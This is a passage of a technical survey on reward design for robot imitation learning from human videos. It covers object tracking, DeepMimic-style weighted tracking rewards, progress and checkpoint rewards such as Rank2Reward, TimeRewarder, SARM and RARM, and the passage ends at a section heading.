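Several recent methods avoid the weighting problem by tracking the object itself. In *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*, Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025) extract the object's position and orientation from one video with depth information, and reward a simulated robot hand for moving the object along the same path. They use the person's hand pose just before contact only to start and guide exploration. The resulting policies outperformed a replay of the recorded trajectory by 55% and imitation learning with artificially varied data by 68%. In the bottle example, measuring only the bottle gives a squared distance of 100 for the failed rollout and 0 for the successful one.

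When a robot is rewarded for making an object follow its path in a human video, every movement earns the same reward until the robot touches the object. *X-Sim* (2025) therefore adds a reward for bringing the gripper close to the object. The object reward is still important. In *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), removing it made learning to grasp far slower, while removing a reward for contact made training unstable.

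Other methods track points on the object instead of its full pose. The point-tracking reward in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) significantly outperformed earlier rewards that estimate the time between two frames. *GenFlowRL* (2025) reports that its point-based reward rose steadily as a real robot arm repeated human demonstrations of four tasks. This result is encouraging, but the test wasn't hard, because the robot followed the expert's movements and the reward didn't have to detect a failure.

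Someone still has to specify the right object. This problem also occurs with rewards that aren't based on distance. *CriticHack* (2026) found that training a robot on the progress model Robometer made it act on the wrong object more often, even as its success rate rose. Tracking is also less suited to a pile of almonds or a stream of beads, which don't have a position and an angle the way a bottle does. Liu and colleagues chose almonds partly to show that learned features can handle such material.

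## Rewards assembled from body measurements and task knowledge

A designer who has joint angles and positions in metres can compare two movements without a learned embedding, but still has to decide how many degrees of error at the elbow are as bad as a centimetre of error at the foot. Designers usually write a separate reward term for each quantity, weight the terms and add them up. *DeepMimic*, which trains simulated characters from motion-capture clips, set a pattern for this weighted sum that many controllers for humanoid robots still follow.

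### The DeepMimic formula

At each step, the character's imitation reward is

r^I = 0.65 r^p + 0.1 r^v + 0.15 r^e + 0.1 r^c.

Each of the four terms has the form exp(−k × error), so it equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows.

| Term | Error | k | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, r^p | Squared angle between the character's joint rotation and the clip's, summed over joints (radians) | 2 | 0.65 |
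| Velocity, r^v | Squared difference in joint velocity, summed over joints (radians per second) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| End effectors, r^e | Squared distance, summed over both hands and both feet (metres) | 40 | 0.15 |
| Centre of mass, r^c | Squared distance (metres) | 10 | 0.1 |

The clip contains only poses, so the target velocities come from the differences between successive poses.

Suppose that at one step each of the humanoid's 12 joints is off by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in angle and 0.5 radians per second in velocity, and that its hands, feet and centre of mass are each 5 centimetres from where they should be.

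| Term | Summed error | exp(−k × error) | Contribution to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Velocity | 3 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| End effectors | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Centre of mass | 0.0025 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The reward is 0.78. If one foot is 30 centimetres off instead of 5 and nothing else changes, the end-effector term falls almost to zero and the reward drops to 0.69. Increasing a single joint's error from 6 degrees to about 20 would lower the reward by the same amount. But moving the foot from 30 to 60 centimetres off lowers the reward by only another 0.003, because the exponential is already close to zero. Each term therefore gives useful guidance only over a certain range of errors, which the designer sets through k.

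The weights also determine how different kinds of error compare. A character that reproduces every joint angle and velocity perfectly but has drifted 30 centimetres sideways earns a reward of 0.79, about the same as the character that was slightly wrong everywhere. Whether the two performances are equally good depends on the task, since sideways drift matters less in a dance than in a walk along a beam.

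When several clips show the same kind of movement, *DeepMimic* scores the character against each clip and keeps the highest score. This avoids averaging two demonstrations into a movement that appears in neither. With one walking clip and four turning clips, the character mostly matched the walk while its target direction was constant and the turns when the direction changed. With very different clips, such as a sideflip and a frontflip, it could imitate only some of them, because taking the maximum adds no reward for using the rest.

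### Adding the task

A clip of a baseball pitch doesn't show where today's target is. *DeepMimic* therefore adds a task reward r^G, which a person writes separately for each task:

r = 0.7 r^I + 0.3 r^G.

For kicking a target, r^G is exp(−4d²) until the foot hits the target, where d is the distance between them in metres, and 1 after the hit. For walking in a given direction, r^G falls if the character is too slow but not if it is too fast. Motion capture cannot supply these decisions about the task.

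The researchers trained policies with each part of the reward removed and tested each one 100 times.

| Success rate | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking a target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throwing a ball at a target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

Imitation alone rarely succeeded, although the character had an expert's kick or pitch to copy. In the throwing task, the character trained without the clip hit the target most often, 93% of the time, but it did so by running towards the target with the ball. If the goal was only to get the ball to the target, the clip made the policy worse. But if the person wanted a throw, running with the ball was reward hacking, and the imitation terms encouraged the throwing motion that the task reward had failed to produce.

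### Where rollouts start and stop

Two decisions outside the formula also affect the result. *DeepMimic* ends a rollout when the character's torso or head touches the ground and gives no reward for the remaining time. It also starts each rollout at a random moment of the clip, with the character in the recorded pose.

The random starts help most with movements such as a backflip. A character that always starts standing must jump before it can discover that turning over in the air earns a high reward. Until it can land, jumping earns less than staying on its feet. If some rollouts begin in mid-air, it can practise the landing from the start of training.

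For the final comparison, the researchers started every character from the same fixed state and let the rollouts continue after a fall. The figures are returns, scaled to a maximum of 1.

| Skill | Full method | Trained without random starts | Trained without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Spinkick | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

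Most of these figures come from one training run each, though the researchers saw consistent behaviour across several. Without early stopping, characters could settle into lying on the ground and miming the movement. (A later section covers the effects of episode endings in general.)

The 0.73 for the backflip is the most worrying number here, because that character never did a backflip. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright. The real flip scored only 0.06 higher, presumably because the hop matched the clip well enough before take-off and after landing. Random starts would have seemed like a minor refinement to anyone who read only the returns.

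The reward formula transfers between bodies better than the trained policy does. The researchers copied the clips' joint rotations onto a simulated Atlas robot, almost four times as heavy as the humanoid, and trained new policies with the same reward. The new policies scored 0.846 for running and 0.630 for a backflip. The humanoid's policies, run on the Atlas without retraining, scored about 0.01.

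### Estimating the pose from video

Motion capture often needs costly equipment and, as Torabi and colleagues point out, can't use existing videos. *SFV* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with YouTube clips. One network estimates where each joint appears in the image, and another estimates the joint rotations in three dimensions. Both performed poorly on acrobatic poses because people in ordinary photographs are mostly upright, so the team retrained them on rotated images.

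The networks treat each frame separately, and the resulting sequence jitters. The next stage therefore searches for a whole movement that minimises

10 × (disagreement with the image positions) + 100 × (disagreement with the estimated rotations) + 25 × (movement between adjacent frames).

The first two parts give less weight to estimates that look unreliable. The third makes the movement smoother, though it must also discourage genuinely fast movements. The result becomes the reference motion for *DeepMimic*'s four terms. The weights and exponents are the same, but the formula measures hands and feet relative to the pelvis, so sideways drift no longer affects their term.

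An error in the estimated pose changes the target, so a character loses no reward for copying the error but loses some for copying the real actor. If the estimate bends one elbow 0.5 radians too far, a character that copies the actor perfectly has a pose term of exp(−2 × 0.25), or 0.61, and loses 0.26 of its reward at that step.

Jitter affects the reward mainly through the velocity term. Suppose the estimate for one joint alternates between 0.05 radians too high and 0.05 too low, at 30 frames per second. A smooth, correct movement still gets a pose term of 0.995, but the target velocity is wrong by 3 radians per second, which cuts the velocity term to 0.41. The simulator's physics limits how closely a character can follow this jitter, because a body with mass can't reverse direction 30 times a second without great force. It doesn't stop the character from copying the elbow error, because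 a bent elbow is physically possible.

Jitter also corrupts the starting states, so the character may begin with extreme joint speeds that it has to recover from. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a second component to learn which starting states lead to high returns.

Their character learned more than 20 skills, with returns from 0.49 for pushing a large object to 0.93 for walking. These returns compare the character with the reconstructed motion, because the team could not directly measure its distance from the actor. A badly estimated pose would therefore raise the score if the character reproduced it accurately. *ViT-H* (2026), a system that controls a humanoid from video, reports both how far the robot's movement is from the estimated reference and how far it is from the true motion, adapted to the robot's body. Twenty people with a background in computer vision or robotics also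 watched the original video with two robot movements below it and chose the better copy.

Motion capture data needs checking too. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) reports that large collections, and the versions converted to a robot's body, often contain a lot of repetition and may include poor segments and inconsistent contacts. The researchers removed poor and physically impossible movements, reduced the repetition and trained on only about 3.5 hours of data.

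### Humanoid robots

Mistakes on a real robot can break its motors, but *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) still uses a simpler reward than *DeepMimic*. It compares the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of selected body parts with the reference, averages each squared error over those parts, passes each average through an exponential, and adds the four results with equal weight. It drops *DeepMimic*'s separate terms for joint angles, hands and feet, and centre of mass. It also subtracts penalties for approaching joint limits, changing commands abruptly, and collisions between parts of the robot's own body.

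Before comparing positions, the method moves the reference to the robot's current location and turns it to face the same way as the robot, keeping the recorded height. A robot that has drifted 30 centimetres sideways can therefore still earn the full reward, unless the designer adds an optional term for global position.

Because this reward averages position errors over the tracked body parts, a large error in one part lowers it only slightly. *PHUMA* (2025), which introduces a collection of humanoid movements, also trains with this reward and lists a position scale of 0.3 metres. With 14 tracked body parts, one foot that is 30 centimetres out of place gives a position term of exp(−1/14), or 0.93. If the robot otherwise matches the reference, it loses under 2% of the maximum tracking reward. The same foot error lowers the reward by almost 15% under *DeepMimic*'s formula, which doesn't average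 over the whole body. *BeyondMimic* partly compensates by ending the rollout if a hand or foot is at a very different height from the reference.

Liao and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to do cartwheels, sprints, a moonwalk and jumps with a full turn, using the same parameters for every motion. In simulation, it completed all 25 of the long recordings they selected, most of which last about three minutes. Because space was limited, they tested the real robot on shorter, deliberately difficult extracts. They describe which motions the real robot completed and how they looked, but give no tracking errors for it. They also report occasional failures when the robot lost track of its position.

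As in *DeepMimic*, the choice of starting points mattered. Three long recordings took 8,000 to 10,000 training iterations to learn when training began more often from sections where the robot tended to fail. With the same reward but uniform starts, the robot couldn't complete any of them after 30,000 iterations.

Systems from 2026 mostly keep the tracking terms and differ in what they add:

| System | Some of the additional terms |
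|---|---|
| *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) | Penalties for varying commands, joint acceleration, joint limits and unwanted contacts |
| *SceneBot* (2026) | Rewards for making the right contacts and for keeping them |
| *VIRGO* (2026) | Reward for tracking a moving object, and 0.1 for each desired contact |
| *CLOT* (2026) | Rewards for time with the feet in the air and for staying up, and penalties for foot height, contact force and torque |

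Contact terms are necessary because a hand can be two centimetres from a box, with almost no position error, and not be holding it. But they can also reward the wrong behaviour. *VIRGO* counts a desired contact if the force exceeds 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, so a light touch earns the same contact reward as a firm grip. The separate reward for moving the object correctly therefore has to encourage a firm enough grip.

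*CLOT*'s weights range from 160 for time in the air to −0.0001 for exceeding torque limits. Each weight multiplies a quantity with its own units, and some quantities are large at every step while others are small or rare. Readers therefore can't infer the designers' priorities from the weights without knowing the typical size of every term.

*Workhorse* (2026) uses *BeyondMimic*'s reward but compares the feet with the reference relative to the torso, deliberately leaving the robot free to step wherever it needs to for balance. Its recordings cover only five parts of the body. A geometric calculation fills in the rest, with each supporting foot flat on the floor. Much of the reference pose used in the reward is therefore calculated rather than recorded.

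It is hard to say which of these terms matter. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking*, changed one design decision at a time and tested each policy on 1,024 motions. Removing the robot's memory of recent steps increased its errors in base position and orientation by 38–50%. They used the same reward throughout, including penalties for foot slip and contact force, so the study doesn't rank the terms. But it shows that systems with different rewards can perform very differently for reasons unrelated to the reward.

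Low tracking error can also hide visible faults. In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics to compare pairs of simulated robots following the same movement. Among pairs with a clear preference, the judges chose the robot with the smaller joint-angle error 80% of the time, averaged over four kinds of movement. Foot-contact accuracy matched their choices 79% of the time, and a network trained on such preferences matched them 91% of the time. The network had an advantage because it learned from the same kind of judgement, and the judges had instructions to look for jitter and sliding feet before overall naturalness. Joint error is still a fairly good guide, but it is weakest when a small pose error accompanies an unsteady foot, because averaging over many joints tends to conceal the unsteadiness.

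### A manipulation task with almost no demonstration in the reward

For handling objects, the designer can go further and take only the goal from the video. Canh, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Human-to-Robot Interaction*, use one network to classify the action in a human video and others to identify the objects. The output is a short command such as "place apple on plate". A simulated arm with a suction gripper then learns to carry out the command with this reward:

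| Term | Weight or size |
|---|---|
| Gripper close to the object | 1.3, falling to 0.325 during training |
| Gripper at the right angle and height | 0.2 and 0.15 |
| Object close to the goal, once the gripper has contact | 2 and 3, over a long and a short distance |
| Object moving towards the goal | 0.8 |
| Collision with the ground or itself | −3 |
| Collision with other objects | −1.5 |
| Running out of time | −2 |
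| Jerky commands | −0.05 × jerkiness |
| Tilting the gripper or object, or leaving the workspace | Depends on the amount |

The video selects the task by supplying the action and the names of the objects, while the designers chose every term, scale and weight in the reward using their knowledge of how robots pick things up. The person's path, speed and grip have no effect on the score, so a video of someone putting the apple on the plate by a different route would produce the same rewards. By the test from earlier in this reference, the method is therefore close to an ordinary task reward.

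The reward terms reflect knowledge of the task. The reward for bringing the object to its goal uses two exponentials, a wide one to guide the arm from far away and a narrow one to reward precision, because a single exponential can't do both. With illustrative scales of 50 and 5 centimetres, the wide one gives 0.74 when the object is 50 centimetres from the goal, and the narrow one gives practically nothing. At 5 centimetres, they give 1.81 and 1.10. The approach reward shrinks during training, so the arm has less incentive to hover beside the object without picking it up.

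The term for moving towards the goal is riskier because it has no matching penalty for moving away. The bonus that led the simulated cyclist to ride in circles had the same flaw. An agent could collect the reward repeatedly by moving an apple back and forth. The rewards for being near the goal discourage this, but whether they are enough depends on the weights.

In simulation, with a tolerance of one centimetre, the arm succeeded in 100% of attempts at reaching, 70% at picking up, and 90% at both moving and putting down. With a tolerance of three centimetres, the success rate for putting down fell to 70%. A looser tolerance can't lower the success rate of the same attempts, so differences of this size are probably noise from a small number of trials. A real arm reached its object in ten out of ten trials and picked it up in eight, but a motion planner controlled it, so those trials tested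 how well the system read the video and did not test the reward.

Taking only an action label from the video avoids problems caused by differences in body, viewpoint and pace, but it makes the reward depend completely on that label. The classifier named the right action in 90% of benchmark videos but only 71% of the team's own recordings. If it misclassifies "pick" as "put", the arm trains on the reward for the wrong task.

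Canh and colleagues use a vision-language model to name the objects, but wrote the reward themselves. Language models can also write reward functions as code, usually from a task description, and a command taken from a video could serve as that description. The video wouldn't supply the reward's terms and weights, so the model would have to choose them, as a human designer does. It might be able to generate a term for keeping a full cup upright, but a command such as "move cup" doesn't specify whether the cup is full. Adding the object's path and the moments of contact to the description would let the code reflect more of the demonstration. A person or program would still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour was good enough or the code needed another revision.

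### The designer's eye as a hidden reward

That decision raises an objection to all these methods. *DeepMimic* acknowledges that a person defined its measure of similarity and that the weights need "some care". Liao and colleagues set their error scales empirically. If a designer trains policies with several sets of weights, watches the results and keeps the best one, the recording and the formula produce the candidates, but the designer chooses among them using an unwritten reward, which is their own opinion of the behaviour.

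This hidden reward may well be closer to the true task reward than the formula is, since the designer can tell a hop from a backflip. But the published formula then gets the credit. Suppose each set of weights has a 10% chance of producing an acceptable backflip by luck alone. A designer who tries 20 sets has an 88% chance of at least one success, but someone who reuses the winning weights on a new movement has only a 10% chance.

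The best evidence against the objection is that the same formulas have been reused. *DeepMimic* applied the same imitation weights to all its clips, and Peng and colleagues kept them for video. Liao and colleagues used one setting for everything from balancing on one leg to cartwheels, and other teams have since adopted their reward. A formula that worked by luck, as in the example, would not keep working on that many new movements. People used their judgement to design these formulas, but they did so once rather than for every skill. The objection is stronger against Kimura and colleagues, who changed their formula for each of four tasks, and against task rewards, which have to be new for each task.

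Defenders can also say that a person can read the terms and correct them. In *SceneBot*, a reward for keeping contact encourages a robot to hold a box firmly, but it also discourages the robot from ever putting the box down. *SceneBot* therefore caps the rewarded duration at half a second. The problem is obvious from the term and takes one line to fix, whereas it would be harder to find or fix in an embedding.

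Reading a reward function is less likely to reveal a problem with how its terms combine, or a missing term. All four of *DeepMimic*'s terms look sensible for a backflip, and only someone watching the character could tell that it had hopped instead of flipping. A designer can also check every term of a joint-angle reward without noticing that none of them accounts for sliding feet.

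## Rewards for checkpoints and progress

Tracking rewards like *DeepMimic*'s need a target pose for every step. A looser design rewards the learner for getting further through the task, at any speed. It assumes that later moments of a successful demonstration are closer to completion, so time in the recording can be used to measure progress.

### When later means closer

In a simple case, the time elapsed in a demonstration measures progress exactly. Suppose the demonstrator loses 1 point for every step before the goal and takes the fastest route. With n steps left, the best possible return is −n without discounting, and it rises by 1 at every step. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *TimeRewarder* to justify measuring progress in time. They assume that actions have predictable results and that each image shows which phase of the task the demonstrator has reached.

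*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the true reward is positive in every state, and concludes that the return still available keeps rising. That doesn't follow, because positive rewards only make the reward already collected rise. In a ten-step task with a reward of 1 per step, the return still available is 10 at the start and 9 after one step.

Real demonstrators also pause, retry, retreat and loop:

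| Event | Example | Effect on a progress label based on time |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The demonstrator holds the bottle still for 20 steps | Identical frames have rising labels |
| Retry | The bottle slips and the demonstrator grips it again | The second grip has a higher label than the first, though the bottle is no closer to the mark |
| Retreat | The hand backs away to get a better grip | The label rises whether or not the retreat helps |
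| Loop | The hand returns to the same place between two pushes | One image has two labels |

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that measuring distance to the goal can count a useful move away from the goal as lost progress, while an estimate trained on time can give credit for it.

Loops cause more trouble. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a hand reaches for a drawer, opens it, puts an object inside and withdraws through the same position. The hand is in that position four steps before the end and again one step before it, so a network that estimates the steps remaining from a single frame may predict the average, 2.5, both times. Its estimates then run 5, 2.5, 3, 2, 2.5, 0 instead of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. If the reward is the fall in this estimate, a perfect copy of the demonstration receives 2.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5 and 2.5, so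 two of its five correct steps earn a penalty. Giving the network several recent frames can solve this if those frames differ between the two visits.

The premise also holds only for successful demonstrations. Someone who drops the bottle at step 30 of a failed attempt is not closer to finishing than at step 29. Liang and colleagues note that time-based labels do not separately mark movement that has no effect or an achievement that is later lost.

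### Checkpoints from YouTube videos

*Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018) applied the premise to three Atari games with very rare rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward is about 100 steps away, so an agent acting at random has almost no chance of finding it.

The videos differed from the agent's version of the game in size, colour and added graphics. The team therefore began by training an encoder for each game on three videos, with two objectives:

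- **Temporal distance.** A network receives two frames from one video and predicts how far apart they are, choosing among 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 and 21–200 frames.
- **Sound matching.** A network receives a frame and a snippet of sound and predicts the distance in time between them. Atari games make distinctive sounds when the player jumps or picks something up, so this objective draws the encoder's attention to important events.

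Neither objective needs actions or scores. The agent never receives sound either, because only the image encoder goes into the reward.

To compare encoders, the team took a frame from one video, found the nearest frame in a second video, and then found the frame in the first video nearest to that one. With an encoder trained on both objectives, the search ended within one frame of where it started for 44.2% of frames, compared with 32.2% for a one-camera time-contrastive network and 30.5% for raw pixels.

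One more video supplied the route. The team placed a checkpoint at every 16th frame and used the reward

r = 0.5 if φ̄(agent's frame) · φ̄(checkpoint) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Here φ̄ is the embedding after subtracting the mean and scaling to length 1. The dot product is then the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so a match requires an angle below 60 degrees. The order is "soft" because after collecting checkpoint n, the agent can collect only n + 1 or n + 2. It can therefore skip single checkpoints but can't jump to the end. The next section describes rewards that require the agent to cover every frame in order.

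Under this rule, the agent can move at a different pace from the demonstration, because a checkpoint stays available until the agent reaches it. The rule also works when the route loops back on itself. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player fetches a key and returns to the start, passing the same places twice. The last checkpoint collected shows which pass the agent is on, even if the images look the same.

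Pauses in the demonstration remain a weakness. If the demonstrator stands still for 160 frames, the video contributes ten nearly identical checkpoints. An agent in the same place could earn 5 points by collecting all ten without moving.

| Game | Imitation reward only | Imitation and game reward | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 37,232.7 | 58,175.1 | 4,743.0 |
| Pitfall! | 54,912.4 | 76,812.5 | 6,464.0 |
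| Private Eye | 98,212.5 | 98,763.2 | 69,571.0 |

These are game scores for the best policies, averaged over 200 episodes. With only the game reward, the same learning algorithm collected no rewards in Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall! and found only the first two in Private Eye. The imitation reward therefore solved most of the exploration problem. The encoder mattered too, because with checkpoints based on raw pixels, the agent reached about 17,000 points in Private Eye and made no progress in the other two games.

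Once the agent could follow the route, the imitation reward was a less complete substitute for the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained without the game reward earned 64% of the score it earned with both rewards. In Pitfall!, it earned 71%. One likely reason is that every checkpoint gives a reward of 0.5, whether the demonstrator is picking up treasure or crossing an empty room. An agent that narrowly misses the treasure may still match the checkpoint, in which case only its game reward would be lower.

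In Private Eye the figure was 99%. But the four videos for that game all scored between 101,500 and 101,800, so the agent was already close to the demonstrators' level and the game reward could add little. The small gap is therefore weaker evidence that the two rewards agree than it seems.

### Learning the order of frames

Checkpoints require a choice of spacing and threshold. Goo and Niekum avoid both choices by using the output of a frame-order network as a measure of progress. Torabi and colleagues compare this network to "shuffle-and-learn", an earlier way of training image features. However, the order of two frames doesn't indicate how much of the task lies between them.

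Rank2Reward also learns from order, training a network to give each frame a score u with the same ranking formula as T-REX. T-REX needs a person to rank whole demonstrations, whereas Rank2Reward compares two frames from the same video and ranks the later one higher.

If the first frame has a score of 0, the probability that a state s comes later than the start is p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s))). The reward is

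r = log p(s) + α[log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))],

where D(s) is a classifier's probability that s came from the demonstrator and α is a weight. The spacing of the scores affects the first term. As u rises from 0 to 2, log p rises by 0.57, but as u rises from 2 to 4, it rises by only 0.11. The order of the frames does not determine whether those two stretches represent equal amounts of work.

The second term is the adversarial reward described earlier. Yang and colleagues added it because the ranking network trains only on the demonstrator's frames and can give high scores to unfamiliar ones. In their maze example, a network trained on 20 demonstrations gave high scores to areas that no demonstrator had visited, and moving towards higher scores didn't necessarily lead to the goal. The classifier lowered the reward in those areas, but it keeps changing during training, so only the ranking part of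 the reward is fixed.

On a real robot arm, the team compared the method with an adversarial method that had no progress term:

| Task | Measure | Rank2Reward | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Final distance from goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Pushing | Final distance from goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
| Sweeping | Objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Pushing round an obstacle | Steps to learn | 4,391 | Failed |
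| Opening a drawer | Steps to learn | 6,079 | Failed |
| Drawing | Steps to learn | 79 | Failed |

The progress term mattered most on the harder tasks, which fits its purpose of guiding exploration. In simulation, Rank2Reward was clearly best on four of eight tasks, but a method based on optimal transport beat it on pushing an object and opening a door.

### Learning how far apart frames are

TimeRewarder learns the size of the gap as well as its direction. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the network learns to predict

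d = (v − u) / (T − 1).

In a video of 101 frames, the distance from one frame to the next is 0.01, and the distance back is −0.01. The training pairs come in both orders, and a gap of Δ frames is chosen with probability proportional to 1/Δ, so short gaps are more common. The reward for a step is the predicted distance from the learner's current frame to its next one, plus a bonus when the task succeeds.

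If the predictions are consistent, moving forward and then back earns nothing overall. Staying still earns 0, and a learner that progresses slowly receives smaller rewards over more steps. The reward therefore avoids the flaw that made the simulated cyclist ride in circles, although a neural network's predictions may not be consistent on unfamiliar frames.

The reversed pairs substitute for failures. Without them, performance fell sharply on two tasks in which the robot often fails to grip an object, because the network scored failed grips as partial progress. But reversed videos differ from real failures. Liang and colleagues observe that a dropped object falls forward in time, so the rewound videos used to train a network may contain nothing like it.

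Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 videos for each. After 200,000 steps of practice, it succeeded nearly every time on nine tasks. It also outperformed the simulator's handwritten reward on nine tasks. They attribute this to better feedback before the robot touches the object. In one rollout, a robot made the motion of opening a window without touching the handle. Rank2Reward rewarded the motion, while TimeRewarder's estimate rose only when the robot made useful contact.

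These results depended on the success bonus, whose weight was ten times the largest progress reward in the first 100 rollouts. Without the bonus, the robot completed parts of the tasks but never succeeded in 200,000 steps. The progress reward made success easier to find, but training still needed a signal that identified success. A person or another program has to provide that signal because the recordings don't.

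### Dividing a task into stages

Time is a particularly poor progress label when demonstrations vary in length. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a fully flattened T-shirt could be labelled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the demonstrator took to flatten it. A network trained on such labels has to predict different numbers from the same picture.

Their solution is to have people mark where each stage of the task starts and ends. The average share of time that stage k takes, ᾱ_k, sets its share of the progress scale. A frame in stage k then has the label

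y = ᾱ₁ + … + ᾱ_{k−1} + ᾱ_k τ,

where τ rises from 0 to 1 over the stage. For example, suppose two people fold a shirt:

| | Pick up | Flatten | Fold | Time-based label when flat | Stage-based label when flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 s | 15 s | 40 s | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Second person | 5 s | 75 s | 40 s | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Picking up and flattening together take an average of 50% of the time, so both flat shirts now have the same label. Stages can also distinguish two visits to the same position if the network identifies the stage correctly. Within a stage, however, the label still rises with time, even while the second person stops to think for 20 seconds during flattening.

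SARM uses one network to identify the stage of a task and another to estimate progress within that stage. It is also trained on rewound footage. Its final estimates correctly classified 35 of 36 recordings of a robot folding shirts as success, partial success or failure, compared with 27 for ReWiND, which uses time-based labels.

The main policy experiment falls outside imitation from observation because it uses the demonstrator's recorded actions. The reward for a short sequence of actions is the estimated progress after it minus the estimated progress before it. Chen and colleagues used this reward to weight examples in behavioural cloning, ignoring sequences that reduced estimated progress. With 200 hours of demonstrations, the resulting policy folded a flat shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. Ordinary cloning on the same data succeeded in 1 and 0 trials, and weighting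 with ReWiND's estimates succeeded in 6 and 3. The comparison with ReWiND is good evidence that better progress estimates can produce better policies, but it does not test what happens when a learner searches for ways to raise the estimate.

### Withholding reward when the match is poor

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to a single demonstration and adds a test of whether the learner's behaviour resembles any part of it. A network that compares five-frame clips is trained on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles. It learns to give high scores to clips from the same part of a video, and low scores to clips from elsewhere or to the same clip played backwards.

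For a new task, the method cuts one successful demonstration into overlapping clips and numbers their progress from 0 to 1 by their position in time. The learner's latest clip c_t is compared with all of them. Let r_j be the best match, g its score and π_j its progress. The estimate p_t and the reward are

p_t = π_j if g(c_t, r_j) ≥ δ_j and π_j > p_{t−1}; otherwise p_t = p_{t−1},

reward = 1 if p_t > p_{t−1}; otherwise 0.

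The threshold δ_j is the *confidence gate*. To set it, the method compares the demonstration with itself, finds the highest score that clip j receives, and subtracts 0.5. Each clip needs its own threshold because a distinctive movement tends to score higher than an uneventful one.

Pausing, looping and repeating an earlier stage all earn nothing, because the learner has to pass its previous best. But if a learner at 0.2 wrongly matches a clip at 0.9, it receives 1 point immediately and then nothing for real progress between 0.2 and 0.9. The gate exists to prevent such matches. The rule also doesn't penalize lost progress or reward regaining it, so a learner that drops an object gets no progress reward for picking it up again.

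Yang and colleagues illustrated the gate with one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. With the gate, the failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one. Without it, the failed attempt received about 1.89 times as much. This is only one pair of attempts, but removing the gate also reduced success in both simulated tasks where the team tested this.

On a real robot, the team used reinforcement learning to steer an existing policy. After 90 practice attempts, the robot folded clothes in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 7 when only success was rewarded and 2 before practice. After 30 attempts, it had succeeded in only 4 of 30 trials, because the reward depends on partial folds, which the robot rarely produced at first. The simulated tests also included a reward of 5 for success and a penalty of 0.5 per step, so they don't isolate the effect of the progress reward.

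The gate does not solve the problem of repeated images. Yang and colleagues list cyclic tasks as a limitation because the same clip can belong at several levels of progress. If a task requires three identical stirs, the learner's first stir may match the third in the demonstration, and the gate would accept it because the match is good.

### One task or many

Most of these estimates are task-specific. Rank2Reward, TimeRewarder and SARM each fit a network to demonstrations of a single task, so a new task requires new data. RARM's comparison network is general, but its progress scale comes from one demonstration. In one simulated task, that demonstration could be a video generated from a picture of the scene and a written instruction.

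General models such as Robometer train on many tasks and take the task as an input. Liang and colleagues report that Robometer's training collection has more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including failed and mediocre attempts, which can teach the model about events that never occur in successful demonstrations. General models usually capture less detail, however. *SARM2* (2026) describes general vision-language models as too coarse for long tasks, and task-specific stage models as accurate but requiring costly annotation. It aims to combine their strengths by sorting behaviour into 22 classes based on elementary actions that many tasks share.

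| Method | What a new task needs | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube checkpoints | A few videos to train the encoder and one for the route | Checkpoint spacing, similarity threshold, how many checkpoints the agent may skip |
| Rank2Reward | Successful videos | Weight of the classifier |
| TimeRewarder | Successful videos and a success signal | How to sample frame pairs, weight of the success bonus |
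| SARM | Demonstrations with marked stages | The list of stages, which mistakes to exclude |
| RARM | One successful video | Which video, clip length, strictness of the gate |
| General model | A description of the task, such as an instruction or goal image | The description, which output to use, how to turn it into a reward |

The last choice in the table is how to turn a progress estimate into a reward. A designer can reward the level of progress or changes in it, which have very different effects (discussed in a later section), or reward only new highs in progress, as RARM does.

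A general model saves the designer from collecting data, but its estimates can be wrong for a particular task. In one of Yang and colleagues' real-robot tests, one arm had to pass a container to the other. After 90 practice attempts, the robot succeeded in 23 of 30 trials with RARM, 14 with a reward for success alone, and 5 with Robometer, whose progress reward was unreliable on this task.

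## Rewards from matching whole trajectories

RARM and the checkpoint rewards locate the learner in the demonstration during the rollout. Another group of methods pairs all the rollout's frames with all the demonstration's frames at once, after the rollout ends, and then divides the resulting score among the steps. The designer doesn't have to place checkpoints but does have to choose the pairing rules, which determine whether a learner can score well by doing the task backwards, stopping halfway or moving too slowly.

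### The cheapest pairing

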